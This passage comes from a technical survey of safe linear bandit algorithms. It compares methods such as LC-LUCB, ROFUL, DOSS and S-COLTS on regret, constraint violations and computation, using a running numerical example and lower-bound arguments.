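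(1 − γ_t)⟨x̃_t, θ*⟩ + 2β_t w_t(x̃_t).

The lowest plausible cost of x̃_t is at most τ, so its highest is at most τ + 2β_t w_t(x̃_t). It follows that 1 − γ_t is at most 2β_t w_t(x_t)/τ. The rule about length in step 3 keeps γ_t above τ/S, so w_t(x̃_t) is at most (S/τ)w_t(x_t). Adding these up over all rounds gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Regret(T) ≤ (2(‖θ*‖ + S)/τ) β_T √(2dT log(1 + T/(λd))),

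where S limits the length of μ*, actions have length at most 1, and β_T uses δ/2.

In the running example, this comes to about 77,000 after a million rounds, slightly worse than the 72,000 for LC-LUCB. Hutchinson and colleagues compare ROFUL with a generic version of the widened-ellipsoid method that uses φ = 1 + 2S/τ. With the same S for θ* and μ*, ROFUL has the smaller bound when ‖θ*‖ < τ. Here ‖θ*‖ is 0.64, so ROFUL would have the smaller bound for a limit of 0.7 but not for 0.5.

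Thinking in directions can also improve the rate. Suppose every allowed action outside the best direction earns less than x* by at least some amount G > 0. This can't happen on a disc, but it is typical for a finite bundle of segments. ROFUL then chooses a wrong direction at most

(32S²β_T²d/(τ²G²)) log(1 + T/(λd))

times. A learner that knows G can run ROFUL until one direction has come up more often than this, and then learn only the greatest safe length along it. The regret is of order d²/(τ²G) + √T/τ, up to logarithms, so d no longer multiplies √T. The benefit takes a long time to appear. For d = 2, G = 0.1 and the running constants, the threshold is about 880,000 plays in a run of a million rounds.

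For action sets made of k segments, a second algorithm, Safe-PE, has regret of order √(dT)/τ², with k appearing only inside logarithms. It works in phases that double in length, playing the most uncertain actions, dropping poor directions and extending the others as far as it can certify as safe. This improves on ROFUL's rate by a factor of √d when there are 2d segments along the coordinate axes, but the advantage disappears with segments to all 2^d corners of a cube, because the logarithm of k is then of order d. Safe-PE requires the noise to be independent between rounds.

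Sridharan and Yoo use the same two sets when an adversary chooses the losses and the learner sees the whole loss function after each round. An ordinary online learning algorithm picks an action from the optimistic set, and a second step moves it into the certified set. For linear losses and a linear constraint, scaling the action down gives √T regret, compared with T^(2/3) for the best earlier method. The result shows that scaling works with learning algorithms other than UCB and Thompson sampling, but it does not cover bandit feedback on reward.

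### What each method requires

| | Limit applies to | Action set | Safe action | Bound in the example, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-LTS | Every played action | Convex, contains the origin | Origin | 31 million |
| LC-LUCB | Every played action | Star-convex around x_0 | Any x_0, with c_0 and r_0 known or estimated | 72,000 |
| OPLB | Average cost of the policy | Any set containing x_0 | Any x_0, with c_0 known or estimated | 130,000 |
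| ROFUL | Every played action | Star-convex around the origin | Origin | 77,000 |

When the safe action is the origin, the learner already knows that its cost is zero and its slack is τ. A user whose safe action is an existing policy can move the origin there only by subtracting that policy's cost from the limit. This is harmless if the user knows the cost exactly. Otherwise, the warm-up of LC-LUCB is safer.

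None of the four methods needs the safety gap Δ, unlike SCLUCB2 and the faster version of Safe-LUCB.

### How the methods perform in simulations

Moradipari and colleagues tested Safe-LTS for 10,000 rounds on a four-dimensional cube with coordinates between −1 and 1. They used noise of 0.1 and drew θ* and μ* from a standard normal distribution and the limit uniformly between 0 and 1. Its regret, averaged over 20 problems, grew at a similar rate to the regret of Thompson sampling with full knowledge of the safe set. Safe-LTS also did better over 30 problems than both Safe-LUCB and linear UCB restricted to the estimated safe set with φ = 1.

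Widened UCB, with φ = 1 + 2LS/τ, beat Safe-LTS on many problems, but on one selected problem its regret appeared to grow faster than √T. Pacchiano and colleagues later proved a √T bound for this kind of widening, so that growth more likely reflects a long early phase than a worse rate. The UCB versions also used a region based on a different norm to make the search easier, which may have affected the result.

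Safe-LTS improved further when the required reach of η_t decreased linearly from φ to zero over the run. This makes sense, since caution sacrifices less reward as the safe set grows. But towards the end the reach falls below 1, the level the proof requires even without a constraint, so this schedule has no regret guarantee.

In the experiments of Pacchiano and colleagues, LC-LUCB had lower regret than Safe-LTS throughout. One set used 3, 5 or 10 dimensions, with as many segments as dimensions, limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and ten runs per setting. Regret was higher for tighter limits. In ten dimensions, however, the best action without a limit has a cost of 0.42, so only the limit of 0.2 rules it out. The other two limits show how long certification takes but don't test a best action on the boundary. A second set used the unit ball in 5 and 10 dimensions with random parameters and limits.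 To make LC-LUCB computable there, the authors replaced the ball with segments in randomly sampled directions.

One test of OPB put the best arm exactly on the cost limit. The four arms had expected rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and expected costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. The first arm was the safe one, and the limit was 0.2. Averaged over ten runs, OPB met the limit and approached the best reward, although its regret was higher than with a limit of 0.8. The theorem's guarantee is much weaker than this result. For a million rounds and δ = 0.01, it bounds regret at about 680,000, which is more than the 600,000 from playing only the safe arm.

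Hutchinson and colleagues compared ROFUL with the generic widened-ellipsoid method on random sets of ten segments, with 30 trials for each range of limits. ROFUL had lower average regret when the limit was between 0.25 and 1. Between 0.05 and 0.25 the averages were similar, but ROFUL's results varied more from trial to trial. ROFUL also beat Safe-PE in ten dimensions with one segment per axis, so Safe-PE's better rate in d is not enough reason by itself to choose it over ROFUL.

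### How the shape of the constraint set changes the rate

With a single linear limit, shrinking towards the safe action always works. With several measured responses that must stay in a known set, the shape of that set matters. Hutchinson and colleagues bound the regret of an explore-first algorithm for this case in terms of sharpness, which measures how far a safety margin ε can push the learner from the best response. The reward can be any known function of the n expected responses, as long as it changes by at most M per unit of response. After T′ exploratory rounds, the required margin is

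ε = 2√2 β_T L/√(2λ + ωT′),

where ω is, as for Safe-LUCB, the information from one exploratory round in the least informed direction. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the regret is at most

2M√n LS T′ + M(T − T′) Sharp(ε) + M max(H, 1) β_T √(8nd(T − T′) log(1 + TL²/(dλ))).

Here β_T uses δ/n, Sharp(ε) is the sharpness of the set of responses that are both achievable and allowed, and H is the largest margin by which that set can shrink without becoming empty. The learner needs a lower bound on H, because T′ must be large enough to bring ε down to H.

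For a bounded convex set, the sharpness is at most proportional to ε. If the origin is inside the set and a ball of radius r around it fits in the set, then moving any point a fraction ε/r of the way to the origin gives it a margin of ε. The distance moved is at most ε/r times the distance from the origin to the set's farthest point. Since ε falls like 1/√T′, the balance is the same as for Safe-LUCB with an unknown gap, and the regret is of order T^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors.

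Sets that aren't convex can have the same rate, provided that every point belongs to some solid polytope inside the set. This condition fails at a cusp, such as the tip of the region between the curves y = x² and y = −x² for x from 0 to 1. Near the tip, a response must be moved inward by about √ε to keep a margin ε from both curves. The loss per round then falls only like T′^(−1/4), and balancing this loss against exploration gives regret of order T^(4/5). If the best response is at the end of an infinitely thin spike, no margin fits around it, and the regret bound grows in proportion to T.

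The T^(2/3) regret for convex sets comes from exploring first, not from the geometry alone. Hutchinson and colleagues extend ROFUL to several responses and again get regret of order d√T when the reward is linear in the action and the convex set contains a ball of radius r around the origin. The learner has to shorten an action by a fraction of at most 2√n β_t w_t(x_t)/r. As with a single limit, this loss depends on the uncertainty of the action played, so it falls as the learner keeps playing in that direction.

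Corners still affect the constants. The sharpness experiments ran six trials on each of three polytopes in three dimensions, all with the same H. Regret after the exploration phase depended on how close to parallel the walls were at the sharpest corner, even though the largest margin that fit was the same in each polytope.

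## Cheaper computation and small violations

LC-LUCB and ROFUL have good regret bounds, but on a general convex action set they need a search in every round that can be intractable. They also need a known safe action. Relaxing the search or using sampling reduces the computation but usually gives a larger regret bound. Accepting small violations removes the need for a known safe action.

### Why the search is hard

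Linear UCB maximises ⟨x, θ̂_t⟩ + β_t w_t(x). This function is convex in x, so its largest value over a convex set lies at an extreme point. A local search can stop at an extreme point that is not the best one, and checking every extreme point can take a lot of computation. For example, a cube in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners.

A common relaxation replaces the confidence ellipsoid with a polytope that contains it and has 2d corners. The polytope is the set of all θ for which the absolute values of the coordinates of V_t^(1/2)(θ − θ̂_t) sum to at most √d β_t. Finding the best action for a fixed θ is a linear problem, so the learner solves one such problem at each corner and keeps the best answer. The bonus for an action x lies between β_t w_t(x) and √d β_t w_t(x). The regret bound therefore grows by up to a factor of √d, from order d√T to order d^(3/2)√T.

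Unknown limits add computation. Suppose there are m limits, ⟨x, μ_i*⟩ ≤ τ_i, with each μ_i* unknown. The usual cautious check, ⟨x, μ̂_i⟩ + β_t w_t(x) ≤ τ_i, is a second-order cone constraint, which defines a convex set with a curved boundary. Solvers handle such constraints well, but more slowly than linear ones. A relaxed safe UCB method solves 2d problems with these constraints per round, and Safe-LTS solves one.

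ROFUL's first step is harder, because the actions that *may* be safe do not form a convex set. In the running example with limit 0.5, suppose the cost estimate is exact, V_t is 100 times the identity and β_t is 1.5. Then (0.65, 0.76) and (0.65, −0.76) may both be safe, but (0.65, 0), halfway between them, is certainly unsafe. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama, 2024) relaxes the confidence set for every limit as well as for the reward, which leaves (2d)^(m+1) problems to solve. There are 16 for one limit in the plane, but about 3.6 trillion for nine limits in nine dimensions.

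### Separate accounts for reward and violations

Once violations are possible, ordinary regret is misleading, because an action over the limit can earn more than the best allowed one. Gangrade and colleagues therefore keep two totals:

Regret⁺(T) = Σ_t max(0, ⟨x* − x_t, θ*⟩),

Violation(T) = Σ_t max(0, max_i (⟨x_t, μ_i*⟩ − τ_i)).

In the running example, a learner could alternate between (0.78, 0.62), which is over the limit, and (0.22, 0.98), which is well inside it. Its average cost would be exactly 0.5, and its ordinary regret would average only 0.026 a round. But the separate totals for regret and violation would grow by an average of 0.048 and 0.14 a round, because good rounds don't offset bad ones in either total.

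Chen and colleagues argue that small violations are often acceptable in practice. A drop in a liver-function score slightly beyond the limit has nearly the same effect on a patient as one at the limit, and engineers build safety factors into their designs. The limit also applies only to expected cost, so individual outcomes can exceed it even when an action is safe. With normal noise of standard deviation 0.1, an action whose expected cost equals the limit exceeds it half the time, and raising the expected cost by 0.01 increases that share only to 54%. The argument fails where harm jumps at the limit, as when a circuit breaker trips.

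A safe starting action can also be hard to find. Gangrade and colleagues give an example in which a second drug has to offset the side effects of the first, so the limit has the form a₁x₁ − a₂x₂ ≤ 0. Giving neither drug meets this limit exactly, which leaves no slack for exploration.

### Optimism about both reward and safety

Their algorithm, DOSS (Doubly-Optimistic Safe Selection), chooses an action as ROFUL does, from the set of actions that meet every limit for at least one plausible choice of cost vectors, but then plays that action in full instead of scaling it back.

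Let ρ_t = 2β_t w_t(x_t). As long as the ellipsoids contain the true parameters, x* is in the set, so the played action earns at most ρ_t less than x*. The played action also meets the limits under some plausible cost vectors, so its true costs exceed the limits by at most ρ_t. Total regret and total violation are therefore each at most Σρ_t, a worst-case bound of order d√T up to logarithms on any convex action set.

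After a million rounds in the running example, DOSS's bound is about 23,000 each for total regret and total violations. LC-LUCB's regret bound was 72,000, with no violations. DOSS's bound does not depend on the slack of any action, so its advantage in regret is larger when the limit is tight.

Large violations are also rare. The sum of ρ_t² grows only like d² log² T, so the total excess in rounds that exceed the limit by more than ε is at most Σρ_t²/ε, and the learner does not need to know ε. For ε = 0.05, this bound is about 11,000 after a million rounds and 16,000 after 100 million, while the bound on all violations rises from 23,000 to 284,000.

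A user can use this by giving DOSS a stricter limit than the real one. With a limit of 0.45 instead of 0.5, the total excess over the real limit is at most about 2,700 in a million rounds. The stricter limit lowers the best reward by 0.014 a round, or about 14,000 in total.

### Where the corners enter

If the limits are known and the action set is a polytope, linear UCB needs to play only the corners. Because there are finitely many corners, the best one usually beats the others by a fixed margin, and regret grows only as log² T. If the limits are unknown, no algorithm can keep both regret and total constraint violation that low.

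A one-dimensional example shows why. The action x lies between 0 and 1, earns x and has cost ax, which must not exceed 0.25. If a is either 0.495 or 0.505, the best allowed action is about 0.505 or 0.495, respectively. The corners are easy to rule out, since 0 earns about 0.5 less than the best allowed action and 1 exceeds the limit by about 0.25. But if the noise has standard deviation 1, telling the two values of a apart near x = 0.5 takes about 40,000 rounds. Until then, an action below 0.50005 loses at least 0.005 a round if a is 0.495, and an action above it exceeds the limit by at least 0.0025 a round if a is 0.505. If the difference between the two values is chosen to suit T, the larger of expected regret and expected violation is at least of order √T for every algorithm.

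Methods that never violate the limit have this √T term in their regret, whereas DOSS can have it in its violations instead. The proof identifies each corner by the d constraint boundaries that meet there. Uncertainty shifts these boundaries but doesn't change which sets of d boundaries are possible.

Suppose the learner maximises x₁ + 2x₂ subject to the known constraints x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ x₁, and the unknown limit x₂ ≤ 0.5. The best corner is (1, 0.5), which earns 2. The unknown limit meets the line x₁ = x₂ at another corner, (0.5, 0.5), which earns 1.5. If uncertainty raises the limit by ρ, this second corner moves to (0.5 + ρ, 0.5 + ρ) and earns 1.5 + 3ρ. DOSS never plays an action that earns less than 2 − ρ, so it can choose this pair of constraints only if 1.5 + 3ρ ≥ 2 − ρ, which means ρ ≥ 1/8. The known constraints x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ x₁ meet at (1, 1), which can appear safe only if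 ρ is at least 0.5.

Let Γ be the smallest ρ at which any wrong set of walls can be chosen, here 1/8. DOSS then chooses wrong sets at most Σρ_t²/Γ² times. When it chooses the right set, optimism puts the estimated corner on or beyond the true one, as at (1, 0.52), so the learner loses no reward but goes slightly over the limit. This gives

Regret⁺(T) of order d² log² T/Γ and Violation(T) of order d√T,

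up to further logarithms in the second bound. The result requires every set of d walls through the best corner to be linearly independent, which rules out duplicate limits there.

The user does not know Γ, and it can be very small because it is a minimum over every wrong set of d walls. With d = 2 and the running constants, the regret bound after a million rounds is about 550/Γ. That is 4,400 for Γ = 1/8 but 55,000 for Γ = 0.01, so the worst-case bound of 23,000 is smaller when Γ is below about 0.023.

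Gangrade and colleagues used the relaxed search in 30 simulations of the two-dimensional example, each lasting 10,000 rounds. In most runs, DOSS chose a wrong set of walls in far fewer than 1% of rounds. Average regret stayed near zero, although regret reached about 100 in a few runs. Violations of more than 0.05 almost stopped accumulating after about 5,000 rounds.

### Sampling the limits as well as the reward

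Safe-LTS, the method of Moradipari and colleagues, samples the reward vector but still checks safety with cone constraints. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, sample the cost vectors too, so that only linear constraints remain. Their framework, COLTS, draws a single random vector ζ per sample and uses it everywhere:

θ̃_t = θ̂_t + β_t V_t^(−1/2) ζ,  μ̃_i = μ̂_i − β_t V_t^(−1/2) ζ for every i.

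The learner then maximises ⟨x, θ̃_t⟩ over the actions that satisfy ⟨x, μ̃_i⟩ ≤ τ_i for all i. If the action set is a polytope, this is a linear programme.

Because the noise has opposite signs in the reward and the costs, a single draw can offset the estimation errors in both. For the best action x*, the noise adds β_t w_t(x*)Z to the sampled reward and subtracts the same amount from each sampled cost, where Z is the component of ζ along V_t^(−1/2)x*. The estimation errors are at most β_t w_t(x*), so if Z ≥ 1, x* meets every sampled limit and its sampled reward is at least its true reward.

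With ζ drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius √(3d), this happens with probability at least 28%, whatever the dimension or the number of limits. If the learner drew separate normal vectors for the reward and each of nine limits, all ten draws would have to be lucky, and the probability of that is about one in a hundred million. Good actions can still come up when some draws are unlucky, but in Gangrade and Saligrama's simulations, separate noise produced useful actions less often as the number of limits grew.

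The length of ζ increases the regret bound by a factor of √d, as in linear Thompson sampling. Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke proved that, in problems without constraints, unmodified Thompson sampling avoids this factor on smooth, strongly convex action sets. Gangrade and Saligrama's claim that all known efficient linear bandit algorithms have this extra factor is therefore too broad for such problems.

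### S-COLTS: scaling towards a safe action

When a random draw loosens the sampled limits, the solution may break the real ones. S-COLTS corrects this by moving the solution towards a known safe action x_0, much as Hutchinson and colleagues do in ROFUL. S-COLTS also has a procedure for when the learner does not know the cost of x_0.

1. Play x_0 until its average cost gives a lower limit Γ_0 on its slack that is at least half the true slack.
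2. In each later round, play x_0 again if (1 + √(3d)) β_t w_t(x_0) is more than Γ_0/3.
3. Otherwise, draw ζ and solve the sampled problem. Call the solution b_t.
4. Play (1 − γ)x_0 + γb_t, with the largest γ ≤ 1 for which the highest plausible costs are within the limits.

Step 2 ensures that x_0 meets the sampled limits, so the problem in step 3 always has a solution. Step 4 uses the cone constraints, but only to find the single number γ, which is easy. (The printed pseudocode plays γb_t, which is correct only if x_0 is the origin. The text has the right mixture.)

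After an unlucky draw, x* may not meet the sampled limits, so the proof cannot compare b_t with x*. Instead, it compares b_t with the solution from the last round in which the learner chose either a good action or one it knew little about, moved towards x_0 until it meets the current sampled limits. Such rounds occur at a constant rate, so that solution is usually recent.

Let x_0 earn g_0 less than x*, and let s_0 be its smallest slack. With high probability S-COLTS never breaks a limit, and its regret is of order

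(1 + g_0/s_0) √(d³T) + g_0 d²/s_0²,

up to logarithms. The second term is the price of playing the safe action in steps 1 and 2. Pacchiano and colleagues' lower bound shows that some cost of order 1/s_0² is unavoidable, but it does not show that the factor d² is.

This term can be large. In the running example with x_0 = (0.4, 0.3), the slack is 0.1, and Γ_0 is typically about two thirds of that. Step 2 then makes the learner play x_0 about 59,000 times before it tries anything else, which adds about 16,000 to the regret. If x_0 is the origin, its cost is known to be zero and step 2 never applies.

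### R-COLTS: resampling without a safe action

R-COLTS leaves out the scaling and accepts small violations. In round t it draws

1 + 4 log(t(t + 1)/δ)

samples, rounded up, solves the sampled problem for each, and plays the solution with the highest sampled reward. Since each draw is lucky with probability above 1/4, the chance that none of them is lucky is at most δ/(t(t + 1)), and these chances add up to at most δ over the whole run. For δ = 0.01, the learner needs 23 samples in the first round and about 130 in round one million.

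If at least one draw is lucky, the played action's sampled reward is at least the true reward of x*. The action's loss and its excess over the limits are then each at most (1 + √(3d)) β_t w_t(x_t), so regret and violation are both of order d^(3/2)√T. In the running example, each is bounded by about 40,000 after a million rounds, compared with 23,000 for DOSS. These bounds hold even if no action has any slack, as when the region within the limits only touches the edge of the action set.

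E-COLTS, an intermediate version, draws one sample per round and adds forced exploration. It requires some action to have slack, but the learner doesn't need to know which one. Its regret bound includes a term that grows like 1/s⁴, where s is the slack of such an action, so it is a poor choice when every action is close to a limit.

*Feasible Action Search for Bandit Linear Programs via Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) offers another option for users who can tolerate violations only at the start. The algorithm first searches for a safe action, then passes it to a method that never breaks the limits. Total violation stays bounded however long the run is, and regret is of order √(d³T)/M*, where M* is the largest slack of any action.

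### Computation and measured run times

The table shows the work per round for nine limits in nine dimensions, when the action set is a polytope.

| | Known safe action | Problems solved in round one million | Regret, up to logarithms and slack | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed safe UCB | Yes | 18 with cone constraints | d^(3/2)√T | None |
| Safe-LTS | Yes | 1 with cone constraints | d^(3/2)√T | None |
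| S-COLTS | Yes | 1 linear | d^(3/2)√T | None |
| Relaxed DOSS | No | 3.6 trillion linear | d^(3/2)√T | d^(3/2)√T |
| R-COLTS | No | About 130 linear | d^(3/2)√T | d^(3/2)√T |

On small problems, relaxed DOSS can solve fewer optimization problems per round than R-COLTS. With one limit in four dimensions, relaxed DOSS solves 64 per round, while R-COLTS needs 130 in round one million with the settings in its theorem. Gangrade and Saligrama, however, say that R-COLTS already has a clear advantage in this case.

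S-COLTS ran about 5.2 times as fast as Safe-LTS on a problem with nine limits in nine dimensions. On a laptop, 100 runs of 50,000 rounds took 18.70 minutes with S-COLTS and 96.66 minutes with Safe-LTS, or 0.22 and 1.16 milliseconds per round. The time saved doesn't matter in a clinical trial but could matter in an advertising system that makes thousands of decisions a second. S-COLTS also had slightly lower regret, and neither method broke a limit in any run.

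The safe action in this test was the origin, so the comparison leaves out the regret from repeatedly playing an uncertain safe action. Both methods also used noise of length 0.5 instead of the √27 ≈ 5.2 that the S-COLTS theorem requires. The regret bound therefore does not apply, but the safety guarantee still holds because step 4 checks every action.

On the same problem, R-COLTS with a single sample per round had a median regret of about 600 after 50,000 rounds, but its total violation was much higher, at roughly 3,300. The violation averaged 0.066 per round, about a quarter of the 0.27 limit, which many users would not call small. One extra sample per round lowered regret markedly and raised violations slightly, and a second extra sample made less difference.

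### Faster learning with quantum access

A quantum version of S-COLTS, published in November 2026, has regret that grows only like a power of log T. Zhang, Wu and Lin (2026), in *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits*, prove that their algorithm, QRS-COLTS, never breaks a limit and has regret of order

√(m + 1) d² (log T)^(3/2) (1 + g_0/s_0),

up to further logarithms, with high probability.

The result assumes coherent quantum access to the joint distribution of reward and costs. For each action, the learner must be able to run, forwards and backwards, a quantum circuit that prepares all possible outcomes in superposition. Estimating an average to within ε then takes about 1/ε uses of the circuit, instead of about 1/ε² ordinary samples.

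QRS-COLTS exploits this by playing one action for a whole stage. If the uncertainty about that action is w, the stage lasts about 1/w rounds and each round adds regret proportional to w. Every stage therefore adds a similar amount of regret, and a run has only about d log T stages.

Ordinary measurements do not provide this access. Zhang and colleagues show that if each round returns a single classical sample, even a learner with a quantum computer cannot avoid regret of order d√T. The method therefore cannot speed up learning from patients or customers. It suits problems where a quantum computer simulates the system, such as tuning the microwave pulse that reads out a qubit without pushing the qubit into a higher energy level.

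## Comparing the guarantees and choosing a method

Once a user has decided what the protection must cover, there are usually only a few algorithms to choose from. Their bounds differ mainly in what the learner must know at the start and how much regret the safety requirement adds.

### The bounds in one notation

The table omits constants and most logarithms. The learning term is the part of the regret bound that would remain without the constraint. The baseline's reward is r, which is Δ_b less than the best action's. The safe action x_0 has reward r_0 and slack s = τ − c_0, so s = τ if x_0 is the origin. S-COLTS's bound also uses g_0, the gap in reward between x_0 and the best allowed action.

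| Method | Constraint | Observed | Known at the start | Action set | Learning term | Cost of safety | Violations | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUCB | Total reward | Reward | r | Any, may change | d√T | d²Δ_b/(αr(Δ_b + αr)) | None | UCB search |
| SEGE | Reward, every round | Reward | An action earning at least b_0 | Ellipsoid | √T | √T/(b_0 − b)² | None | Formula and one convex problem |
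| SCLUCB | Reward, every round | Reward | r, lower bound on Δ_b | Convex, contains unit ball | d√T | d² log T/((αr)²(Δ_b + αr)²) | None | UCB search |
| Safe-LUCB, gap known | Cost, every round | Reward | B, Δ | Convex or a finite list | d√T | d² log T/(τ²Δ²) | None | UCB search |
| Safe-LUCB, gap unknown | Cost, every round | Reward | B | Convex | d√T | (dT/τ²)^(2/3) | None | UCB search |
| LC-LUCB | Cost, every round | Reward and cost | x_0 | Star-convex | d√T | (1 − r_0)d√T/s | None | UCB search, easy on segments |
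| ROFUL | Cost, every round | Reward and cost | Origin is safe | Star-convex | d√T | d√T/τ | None | Harder than UCB search |
| OPLB | Average cost of each policy | Reward and cost | x_0 | Any | d√T | d√T/s | Single actions may exceed the limit | Hard in general |
| S-COLTS | Cost, every round | Reward and cost | x_0 | Convex | d^(3/2)√T | g_0 d^(3/2)√T/s + g_0 d²/s² | None | One linear problem |
| DOSS | Total excess cost | Reward and cost | Nothing | Convex | d√T | None | d√T | Hard in general |
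| R-COLTS | Total excess cost | Reward and cost | Nothing | Convex | d^(3/2)√T | None | d^(3/2)√T | About log T linear problems |

"UCB search" means that the method maximises jointly over actions and parameters, as linear UCB does, and adds its own safety check. "None" under violations means no violations with high probability.

### What the table leaves out

SEGE's bound is on expected regret, while the other methods' bounds hold with probability 1 − δ, as Moradipari and colleagues point out. A user can convert one kind into the other. In the running example, a bad round adds at most 1.28 to regret, so with δ = 0.01 the runs in which the confidence ellipsoid fails can add up to 12,800 to linear UCB's expected regret over a million rounds. Setting δ to 10^−6 reduces this to about 1.3 and raises the bound itself only from 23,300 to 25,300. Converting a bound on expected regret gives a weaker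 guarantee for a single run, since Markov's inequality still allows regret to be ten times the bound in up to a tenth of runs.

The methods also measure regret against different actions, since a cost limit can rule out the best action and a reward floor cannot. If the limit in the running example fell from 0.5 to 0.05, the best allowed reward would fall from 0.596 to 0.425. Over a million rounds, that would reduce total reward by 172,000, none of which would count as regret. Total reward is therefore a better measure than regret for comparing two requirements.

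The difference between d and d^(3/2) can also be misleading. It is a factor of √d, which is 10 for d = 100, but UCB methods lose this advantage over sampling when they need the relaxed search. They keep it when the exact search is easy, as it is for LC-LUCB on a modest number of segments. In two dimensions √d is only about 1.4, yet the bound for Safe-LTS was about 430 times the bound for LC-LUCB, so the constants matter far more there.

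The powers of α, Δ and s show how quickly regret grows as the requirement gets stricter. Yang and colleagues' two-phase method plays the baseline until the saved reward can cover any later shortfall, then runs linear UCB without safety checks. With the running example's floor (α = 0.2) and a known baseline gap of 0.14, it needs about 2,300 baseline rounds, while SCLUCB needs about 76,000 conservative rounds to pass its eigenvalue test. Halving α to 0.1 raises these figures to 6,500 and 504,000. If the gap is unknown, SCLUCB's leading term grows like α^−4. Halving the safety gap Δ makes Safe-LUCB explore for four times as long, and halving the slack s roughly doubles the regret that safety adds to LC-LUCB.

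Some bounds on the number of cautious rounds exceed the length of the run, but not every algorithm has to play that many. CLUCB explores whenever its test passes, so it may play fewer baseline rounds than its bound allows. In the running example, the formula from Kazerouni and colleagues gives a bound of 1.7 million baseline rounds, while numerically maximising the inequality in their proof gives about 12,200. SCLUCB and Safe-LUCB have to play all their cautious rounds, so a user can work out before the run whether any time will be left to benefit from learning.

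### Lower bounds for unknown limits

Pacchiano and colleagues prove that a small slack must increase regret. They compare two problems that differ only in the cost of one arm. Both problems have separate arms, standard normal noise and a limit on each policy's average cost. Let D = (1 − r_0)/7.

| Arm | Reward | Cost in the first problem | Cost in the second problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | r_0 | τ − s | τ − s |
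| Best | 1 | τ + 2s | τ + 2s |
| Middle | r_0 + 3D | τ + 2s | τ − s |

The full construction adds arms that are never worth playing. In the first problem, the best policy plays the safe arm two thirds of the time and the best arm one third, for an average cost of exactly τ. In the second, the middle arm has the same cost as the safe arm and a higher reward, so it should replace the safe arm.

A learner with low regret in both problems has to find out which one it faces, and only plays of the middle arm tell it. The two possible costs are 3s apart, so this takes at least about 1/(9s²) plays. In the first problem every one of those plays loses 4D, because the middle arm uses up as much of the cost allowance as the best arm and earns less. The total loss is at least

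4D/(9s²) = 4(1 − r_0)/(63s²).

This is slightly more than the (1 − r_0)/(21s²) in the theorem. The printed proof has an error in the information gained per play, but its figure for the loss per play is also too low, so the theorem's constant is still valid. Another error, which doesn't affect the argument, is the claim that playing only the middle arm is optimal in the second problem. Mixing it with the best arm earns more. The 2020 version by Pacchiano and colleagues gives a bound of 1/(6s²), but its construction uses rewards of up to 4 in a model that limits them to 1.

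For linear bandits, the journal version combines this with the usual lower bound for learning:

max( d√T/(8e²), (1 − r_0)/(21s²) ).

When the safe action's cost is unknown and the slack is small, the second term matches the regret of LC-LUCB's warm-up to within a logarithmic factor. This term doesn't grow with T, whereas the main term that safety adds to LC-LUCB's regret is √T divided by the slack. Chen and colleagues cite the result as proof that the inverse dependence on slack in existing regret bounds is necessary, but it proves this only for the part of the regret that stays constant as T grows.

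A one-dimensional example shows that √T/s is also unavoidable. Let the action x lie between 0 and 1, with reward x and safety constraint ax ≤ τ. The origin is the safe action, so the slack is τ. If a = τ, the best action is x = 1. If a = τ + ε, the largest safe action is τ/(τ + ε). With normal noise of standard deviation R and ε = R/√T, Pinsker's inequality implies that the probability of any event over T rounds differs by at most 1/2 between the two cases.

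Now suppose a learner respects the limit throughout with probability at least 1 − δ when a = τ + ε. When a = τ, it must then stay at or below τ/(τ + ε) in every round with probability at least 1/2 − δ. Its expected regret is at least

(1/2 − δ) · R√T/(τ + R/√T),

which is about R√T/(2τ) for large T. The same argument covers limits on average cost if x is the policy's average action. LC-LUCB, OPLB and ROFUL therefore have the right dependence on T and on slack when the safe action earns nothing.

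The upper and lower bounds still don't match in their joint dependence on dimension and slack. The lower bounds contain d√T and √T/s separately, but the upper bounds contain d√T/s. S-COLTS also has a term of order d²/s², where the lower bound has only 1/s². The constants also differ widely. In the running example, the one-dimensional lower bound is 98 at a million rounds, while LC-LUCB's added regret from safety is 48,000.

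If the learner may exceed the limit, slack no longer matters. Chen and colleagues prove that regret and violations can't both grow more slowly than √T, and DOSS achieves that rate in T. When the learner doesn't measure the limited quantity, no lower bound matches Safe-LUCB's T^(2/3) regret bound.

A method that meets a reward floor in every round also meets it in total, so the lower bound for cumulative baselines applies to SCLUCB too. For a fixed baseline gap, that bound grows like 1/α as α shrinks, while the number of conservative rounds SCLUCB plays grows like 1/α². The construction by Pacchiano and colleagues suggests that the extra factor of 1/α may be unavoidable, since each cautious step under a per-round floor gives little information. It doesn't prove this, because it changes an arm's cost without changing its reward, which is impossible when the constraint is on the reward itself.

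### The running example at two horizons

The next table applies the bounds to the running example, with a reward floor of 0.4 in the first three rows and a cost limit of 0.5 in the rest. The last column is the regret of a company that always plays the baseline or the origin.

| Method | Learning, T = 10,000 | Safety, T = 10,000 | Learning, T = 1,000,000 | Safety, T = 1,000,000 | Never learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
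| Two-phase, total reward | 1,800 | 330 | 23,000 | 330 | 1,400 / 140,000 |
| CLUCB, total reward | 1,800 | 1,400 | 23,000 | 1,700 | 1,400 / 140,000 |
| SCLUCB, every round | 0 | 1,700 | 23,000 | 83,000 | 1,400 / 140,000 |
| LC-LUCB, measured cost | 1,900 | 3,700 | 24,000 | 48,000 | 6,000 / 596,000 |
| Safe-LUCB, unmeasured cost | 1,000 | 14,500 | 15,000 | 560,000 | 6,000 / 596,000 |
| DOSS, small violations | 1,800 | 0 | 23,000 | 0 | 6,000 / 596,000 |

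CLUCB's safety figures use the numerical maximum of 12,200 baseline rounds, capped at 10,000 for the shorter horizon. SCLUCB's figure at 10,000 rounds is the average regret from playing only conservative actions, as its threshold requires. DOSS's total violations have the same bounds as its regret, 1,800 and 23,000.

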